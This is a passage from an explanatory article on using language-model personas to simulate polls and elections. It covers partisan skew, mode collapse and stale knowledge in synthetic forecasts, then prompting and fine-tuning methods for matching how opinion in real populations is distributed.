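- added subjective traits, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, in the model's own words
- a free description of the person, which the model wrote from the census traits

With Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and voter, the census personas came closest to the real results. The more the model wrote, the further left the vote moved, until the Democrat won every state in the 2024 simulation. Donald Trump actually won 31 of them. The 2016 and 2020 simulations also drifted left, even though those results were probably in the models' training data. The pattern also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned right.

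In the silicon sampling formula, the census supplies $P(B)$, the mix of people. When a model fills in a persona's political affiliation, it determines part of that mix, and the affiliations it assigns need not match those of the real electorate. Li and colleagues also found that longer descriptions were more positive. Words such as "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was rarely mentioned. The personas' tastes shifted along with their politics, for example towards *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

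I think the comparison between levels of detail is convincing evidence that model-written text adds a skew. The size of the skew is much less certain, because each persona cast a single vote. If the added detail raised every persona's chance of voting Democratic from 48 to 53 percent, votes drawn with those probabilities would give the Democrat 53 percent. But if every persona collapsed to its more likely choice, the Democrat would get 100 percent. A sweep of all the states could therefore come from a large skew, or from a small one combined with this collapse.

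### The 2026 midterms

Most election tests use results that the model may have seen in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this by using forecasts for 14 Senate races that the company fixed five weeks before the vote. Verasight, which sells human surveys, made the synthetic data itself, so the study tests Verasight's own system, not any synthetic-polling company's product.

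For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a detailed breakdown of the population, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight compared the forecasts with preliminary results from two days after the election and with polling averages from the day of the forecasts.

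| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses extra weight. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around that lean. Without the lean, the root-mean-square error would be about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecast and 5.1 for the polls. The synthetic forecast's stronger Republican lean therefore accounts for about two thirds of the difference in squared error. With only 14 races, one more correct winner is weak evidence of better accuracy.

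Collapse onto majority choices can't easily explain this result, since Verasight added up probabilities. The method matters for this model. When GPT-6 Sol had to pick options in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region gave an identical pair of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for people. The Senate forecast, by contrast, mostly got the direction of differences between groups right (a correlation of 0.79 with a survey of voters) but made them too small. In Verasight's earlier national test, which also used probabilities, simulated Republicans and Democrats were both less partisan than real ones.

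Out-of-date information is a more likely cause of the lean. *Turnout or persuasion?* (Bronner, 2026) estimates that about 70 percent of the Democratic gain since 2024, across 13 Senate races, came from changes in who voted. Ballots are secret, so this figure comes from a statistical model. If it is roughly right, each persona in a sample weighted to the 2024 electorate could vote realistically and the total could still be too Republican. The forecast's errors were also especially large among people who hadn't voted in 2024. But the polls leaned the same way, so some of the error may come from changes in the last five weeks, which neither method could capture.

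An academic test on the House elections missed in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news. The simulated Democratic margin was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. According to Verasight, the final polling averages missed the House popular vote by more than 4 points. Even if the polls understated the Democratic margin by that much, the simulated margin was probably still several points too high.

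The added detail moved the estimate towards the Democrats compared with personas based on demographics alone, which Jonaitis and colleagues describe as the correct direction. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, more detail moved votes to the left in every election. A skew like that will look like an improvement in any year when the country also moves left, so results from one election aren't enough to distinguish it from a real improvement.

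### Collapse, partisan skew and stale knowledge

These three errors should leave different traces:

| Error | Direction of the miss | If researchers add up probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Towards whichever side leads in each group | Shrinks, if the probabilities are realistic |
| Partisan skew | Towards the same party in most places and years | Remains |
| Stale knowledge | Towards the situation at the last update | Remains, but should not appear for past elections the model knows |

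*General Decision Models* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of skew without collapse. It simulates about 330,000 voters in the 2024 presidential election with a model that returns a probability for each choice instead of writing text. When the personas had only demographic traits, every state the simulation got wrong was one that Trump won and it had predicted for Kamala Harris. Each state had thousands of simulated voters, so chance can't explain this. Liberal Republicans also switched to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats switched to Trump.

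The Senate test can largely rule out majority-choice collapse, but it can't separate stale knowledge from skew, because it covers one election and both errors could shift the result in the same direction. Li and colleagues can detect skew because the drift recurs across three elections, but they can't tell how much collapse amplified it. Yang and colleagues' experiment shows a lack of diversity directly and involves no party or recent event, though GPT-4's tendency to favor bicycle projects is also a skew. Qi and colleagues find errors that persist when they repeat the question. These errors could arise because the model represents a group inaccurately or because it collapses onto one answer, and only the model's underlying probabilities would show which.

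A cleaner test would record both a single vote and a probability from the same personas, for past elections and for one that has not yet happened. None of these studies does all of this.

Fixing one error can also worsen another. In the earlier national test, Verasight added current news to its prompts to update the model's knowledge. The personas' answers then followed national figures in the news as if those figures were instructions, and the answers converged.

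Simulated votes can also come close to real results. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with personas based on a Czech panel survey. It used soft voting, in which each persona contributes a probability for every party instead of a single vote, so a small party can gain vote share even if it is nobody's most likely choice. The GPT-4o models' errors were within the range of those in late polls by major Czech agencies. But the election result was already public when OpenAI trained these models, so the study is weak evidence of how well they would predict future elections.

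### The dispute over synthetic polls

Companies that sell simulated respondents make much stronger claims than the academic evidence supports. *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article in Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin, describes the record of Aaru, a startup valued at $1 billion. The day before the 2024 election, Aaru's model had Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. Cofounder Cameron Fink said afterwards that the results were "within margin of error", but a margin of error requires a random sample of people, which Aaru didn't have. The forecast is still weak evidence against the method, because the four states were close and many polls of real people also got them wrong.

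Aaru says its system has improved since and is now more accurate than polling. It has published two examples in which its estimate was closer than a survey to a real-world figure, but neither was a prediction made in advance. Silver Bulletin also has an interest here, since its forecasts depend on polls.

Ben Warner, cofounder of the rival company Electric Twin, argues more carefully that academics' failure to make the method work doesn't show that a company with more money and better technology would fail. Electric Twin makes several predictions for each simulated person, using different models and prompts, and averages them. Warner showed the newsletter a comparison in which this approach beat a method from an academic paper. He conceded that other data would probably not predict votes better than asking people, but thought his system could help model turnout.

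Warner is right that Verasight's Senate forecast, a test of one system, doesn't settle what another can do. When Verasight combined GPT and Claude models in its national test, the overall error hardly changed. Averaging would help if the models made different mistakes, so this result suggests that the two families share many of their errors. Electric Twin could respond by publishing forecasts before an election, for each group of voters as well as the total.

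## Experiments that ask for the distribution or retrain the model

In a simulated survey, a model answers as one person at a time. A researcher who only needs to know how opinion in a population divides can skip the simulated respondents and ask the model for the percentages.

### Asking for the percentages

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution from the same model: reading the probabilities of the option letters, having the model write a string of 30 answers as if from 30 people, and having it state the percentages directly. The questions came from Pew surveys, international surveys of values, and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. Each prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and some also gave that group's real answers to five similar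 questions. The table shows the average total variation (TV) distance between the model's distributions and the groups' real answers.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Option-letter probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| The same, with an adjusted temperature | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |

Giving every option an equal share scores 0.363, which is better than the letter probabilities did. Stating percentages instead improved GPT-4's score from 0.550 to 0.229, but an even split would achieve more than half of that gain. Only the improvement beyond 0.363 requires information about how people answer.

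The adjusted temperature helped GPT-4 far more than one would guess from the survey sweeps with GPT-4o, probably because the researchers applied it only to the option letters and could therefore exceed the interface's limit. It barely helped Llama, as we would expect if Llama often ranks the options in the wrong order.

Even a perfect sampler would have an error of 0.115 under the 30-answer method, because it draws so few answers. If that sampling noise combines with the model's own error as independent errors do, it explains about half of the difference between the last two rows for GPT-4 and 30 percent of the difference for Llama.

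On two of the three surveys, Meister and colleagues also paid people to guess the percentages. Their guesses were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. The researchers don't find this reassuring, since people are known to be bad at guessing what the other party thinks, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses. The models' estimates also still reflected stereotypes. When given only a group's name, the models estimated on average that 13 percent of Democrats were very unlikely to read a given book, when the real figure was 33 percent. Giving the models the real answers to similar questions greatly reduced this error.

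Jang and colleagues directly compared silicon sampling with asking for the distribution. On the 100 Pew questions, GPT-4o's pooled persona answers had a TV distance of 0.46, while a single call that asked for the population's percentages, without personas, had a distance of 0.22. Three small open models showed the same pattern, with distances of 0.44 to 0.53 for personas and 0.24 to 0.29 for stated percentages.

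Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse partly to raters' preference for typical text, apply the same idea to open-ended requests in a method they call Verbalized Sampling. The user writes "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, with larger gains for more capable models. On the Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between Verbalized Sampling (0.23) and their own request for percentages.

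For open-ended requests, most of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling seems to come from requesting many answers together, so that the model has its earlier answers in context. Asking for probabilities may not add to the benefit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one call, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8 percent with the plain request and 87.2 percent when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent.

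### Why a model can state a split it doesn't produce

If GPT-4o had no information about how Americans divide, its stated percentages would be no better than a guess. With the same weights and questions, asking for percentages produces less than half the error of asking for single answers. At least some of the missing spread is therefore still in the model but is lost when it has to give a single answer.

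Post-training offers a plausible explanation, since it teaches a model to give the best reply to a request. When the request is to choose an option, the best reply is one letter, and the model gives that letter nearly every time. When the request is for the share of people who choose each option, the best reply is a table of percentages. On this view, a model that returns the same table every time still has mode collapse, but the collapse is harmless because the table itself shows how opinions vary.

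The lists that GPT-4o writes fit this explanation. Jang and colleagues asked the model for 20 answers in one reply, distributed according to a stated target, and repeated the request ten times. The lists matched the targets closely, but the answers came in almost the same order each time (rank correlations of 0.97 or more). For a fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails. It was composing a list that looked like a sample instead of drawing answers at random. When the researchers asked for only one answer per reply, the usual collapse returned, with distances from the target of 0.30 to 0.60. With five answers per reply, the distance was at most 0.20 for every target.

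These laboratory results provide little evidence about knowledge of public opinion, because the prompt contained the target distributions. GPT-4o was close to copying when it stated them with an average error of 0.03. The Pew result is better evidence because the percentages weren't in the prompt.

Stated percentages were more accurate than personas even on the questions where the stated percentages did worst. Jang and colleagues checked the 25 Pew questions on which the stated percentages had the largest errors. The average error was 0.339 for the stated percentages and 0.494 for the personas. Picking the questions this way puts the stated percentages at a disadvantage, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that personas would be safer on topics the model has learned less well.

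### What the percentages leave out

Percentages for separate questions don't show how individual respondents combine their answers. If half of a population supports a carbon tax and half supports stricter immigration rules, the share that supports both could be anything from 0 to 50 percent. A researcher could request the combined percentages for two questions, but ten questions with five options each have almost ten million combinations of answers. Researchers need individual records to run a regression or test whether one attitude predicts another.

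Özkan proposes having the model output the population's percentages once, then using ordinary software to assign each character an answer that suits its profile while keeping the overall percentages. This takes one model call per scenario, however many characters there are. The assignment rule determines the links between answers, so those links are only as realistic as the rule.

Stated percentages can also be too spread out. On Turkish questions from the World Values Survey, Özkan found that Verbalized Sampling brought three model families 7 to 10 points closer to the human distribution (a TV distance about 0.07 to 0.10 lower). But the standard deviation for all three rose from 0.40–0.56 to 1.26–1.37 times the human figure. Sharpening the distribution reduced the excess spread but shifted the mean, which made the match four points worse. An adjustment that kept the mean fixed brought the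 standard deviation down to 1.11 times the human figure and improved the match by about two points. However, researchers need human answers to know how much to adjust.

A more serious concern is that GPT-4o may have seen the survey results Jang and colleagues used in its training data, since Pew had published them years before the experiment. Özkan tested for this kind of recall with a past Turkish election. The model's stated vote shares were within 0.051 of the official result, closer than survey respondents' reports of how they had voted (0.095). Özkan attributes this to recall. When the model instead answered as individual characters, the largest party received 88 percent of the vote, compared with 42.6 percent in the actual election.

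Özkan also tested whether the model reasons about the people in the prompt. Changing a relevant detail moved the average answer by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but changing an irrelevant detail, as a control, moved it by 1.49 points, so the response to the relevant detail is not evidence of reasoning.

Recalling poll results does no harm if the user only wants a figure that a poll has already measured, but that user could look up the poll. The method would be most valuable for a new question or an unsurveyed population, where Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the percentages in advance.

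### Varying the prompt from call to call

Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona, for example when the personas later talk to one another. For these, Jang and colleagues recommend their randomly varied prompts, which lowered the TV distance from 0.46 to 0.36. On a subset of 13 questions, varying only the order of the options produced 60 percent of the improvement, and varying only the wording produced 56 percent. Varying both produced nearly all of it, and varying the persona's position added nothing.

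The original answers were almost unanimous, so nearly any added noise would bring them closer to the human ones. The best evidence that the new variation isn't just noise is that the gap between Democratic and Republican personas became more realistic. Noise that affects every persona alike should make that gap harder to detect, but the number of questions with a significant difference between the two groups rose from 27 to 33 out of 50.

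Another check is weaker than it looks, because pure noise can pass it. For the open model Qwen3-8B, varying the prompts reduced the distance between the pooled answers and the percentages the model states from 0.507 to 0.291. The answers also ended up closer to those percentages than to equal shares (0.360). Suppose a model states 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent for five options but always outputs the first. If half of its answers were instead drawn uniformly at random, the distance from its stated percentages would fall from 0.60 to 0.25, while the distance from equal shares would still be 0.40.

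Varied prompts also helped when the personas matched the actual respondents to each question. For GPT-4o, the distance fell from 0.48 to 0.39, and three open models improved by more. But on eight questions with only two options, varying the prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's error from 0.150 to 0.222. With two options, shuffling the order can do little except push answers towards 50/50.

For free-text questions, which have no options to shuffle, the researchers varied only the wording. This raised entropy by an average of 0.98 nats across four models and five questions, such as what the country's most important problem is, while changes to spacing and punctuation raised it by 0.01. These tests had no human answers for comparison, so they don't show whether the added variety matches the spread of human opinion. Jang and colleagues also can't explain why a new order or wording changes an answer that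 is otherwise so stable.

### Free-text answers placed on a scale

Market researchers have tried to avoid the collapse by not requesting a number at all. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, used 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. In total, 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy the product, from 1 to 5. The method has five steps:

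1. The model receives a persona, with details such as age and income, and a picture of the product idea.
2. The researchers ask how likely the person is to buy it, and the model replies briefly in its own words.
3. A second model converts the reply into an embedding. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale.
4. Software computes the cosine similarity between the reply and each statement, subtracts the lowest of the five values, and rescales the results to sum to one.
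5. The researchers average the results over six sets of reference statements, then over all the personas.

Leaving out a small constant, the share of a reply that goes to rating $r$ is

$$p(r) = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_k (\gamma_k - \gamma_{\min})}$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the reply's similarity to the statement for that rating. One reply therefore becomes a whole distribution of ratings.

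For comparison, the researchers also had the models give a number directly, or write a reply and then rate it in a separate call. They measured the match between distributions as 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative percentages, so 1 is a perfect match. They also measured the correlation between simulated and human average ratings across products, as a share of the highest correlation that the noise in the human data allows.

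| | GPT-4o: match | GPT-4o: product ranking | Gemini 2.0 Flash: match | Gemini 2.0 Flash: product ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct number | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 | 80% |
| Text, then a rating by the model | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 90% |
| Text, then similarity | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | about 90% |

The direct ratings clearly collapsed. The models usually answered 3, sometimes 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, while most people answered 4 or 5. The occasional 2s and 4s were still enough to rank the products fairly well, so the main improvement is in the distribution. Temperature again made little difference here (the researchers tried 0.5 and 1.5).

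Maier and colleagues conclude that narrow ratings come from how researchers ask for them, not from a basic limit of language models. The middle row of the table supports this, since the match improved a lot even though the separate rating was still a single whole number. But the narrow distributions came back when the rating prompt had no worked examples.

The similarity method supports the claim less well, because the conversion creates spread. Suppose a reply has similarities of 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.68 to the five statements. The method converts these to 0, 9, 22, 36 and 33 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.95. If every persona gave this same reply, the simulated survey would still look like a population with varied opinions.

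A control in the same study shows that a simulation can produce a realistic distribution and still rank products poorly. Removing all personal details from Gemini's prompts raised the match with the human distribution to 0.91 but lowered the ranking score from 92 to 50 percent. This is partly because people gave nearly all the products an average of about 4.0, so one fixed distribution fits most of the surveys even if it doesn't distinguish a good product from a bad one.

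Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, and say it is unclear how well these statements would work elsewhere. In another test, on how relevant people found each product, new statements gave a match of 0.81 and a ranking score of 82 percent, which is encouraging, although the surveys and participants were the same. The method captured differences by age and income fairly well, but not by gender, region or ethnicity. All the researchers work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, or Colgate-Palmolive, a maker of personal care products, and both companies could gain from a cheap substitute for consumer surveys.

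### Training on how people divide

Fine-tuning on survey results changes the model itself, unlike these prompting methods, and in theory enough of it should give a model the right spread of opinion.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset that pairs groups of people with the distributions of their survey answers and is 6.5 times as large as earlier ones. Training on it brought models 32 to 46 percent closer to the human distributions, by Wasserstein distance, than the best alternatives. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks. It finds that ordinary post-training can make models worse at covering the possible answers, matching a distribution and adapting to examples in the prompt. The additional training it proposes improved all three, even compared with the base models.

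Skobelev and colleagues tested how much human data such training needs. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on individual answers to the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one question. The researchers divided the chance that two of the model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much. The table gives the range of medians over the three surveys.

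| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

After about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Each example is one person's answer to one question, so 3,000 examples is only about eight answers per question on the General Social Survey, which has 376 questions. Training on fewer examples could move a model away from the human level. Early in training on that survey, the ratio for Qwen3.5 2B rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it came back down.

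Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 2B's answers were almost exactly as varied as people's, but they were spread over the wrong options. Its median TV distance from the human answers was at least 0.318 on all three surveys, an error that measuring variety alone would miss. Fine-tuning on all the data reduced the four models' median distances to between 0.06 and 0.11, so it corrected which answers were common as well as how varied they were.

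None of the four models was clearly over-dispersed on the surveys, but two were when they wrote programs. Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of the models' programs and human solutions to the same problems. The ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models showed too much variety, and both Gemma models showed too little. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four closer to 1. Some of the excess variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. The researchers also found over-dispersion in an artificial language when they trained small models from scratch on little data.

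The survey results held for people whose answers the researchers had kept out of training. But those people answered the same questions used in training, so this test doesn't show how the model handles new questions. The training also can't teach the model how one person's answers relate to each other, because each prompt contains only a group and one question. If a researcher draws the answers separately, two attitudes that go together among real members of a group will be unrelated among the simulated members.

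### What carries over to new questions

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small chat model, on 70 percent of about 1,500 Pew questions and tested it on some of the rest. The target for each question was the percentage of people who chose each option.

| | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
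| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model, unseen questions | 0.13 |

The distance is in scale points. A single temperature, which Jo chose using human data, improved the distance a bit more than half as much as fine-tuning did. The best temperature for each question did slightly better than fine-tuning, but finding it requires the human answers to that question, so it can serve only as a benchmark.

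Training on one topic also helped on others. Jo fine-tuned the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on the rest. The model improved in nearly every combination. Some of the largest gains came from training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions. Related topics helped most, so a survey on a subject far from the training data will probably benefit less.

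Open-ended answers improved much less. Jo also trained the model on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers from a survey of 100 people, to questions such as what people read besides books. On unseen questions, the average total variation distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. For a fifth of these questions, the model still gave none of the survey answers. Jo used only a tenth of the data for training in this test, so more data might help.

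The two kinds of training had different side effects. After training on the Pew questions, the model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that training it to spread its answers over the letters A, B and C made it less sure of its answer when only one letter was correct. After training on *Family Feud*, the model did better on MMLU but cut off about one in three short stories early. Its jokes also became more varied, but it consistently stopped before the punchline.
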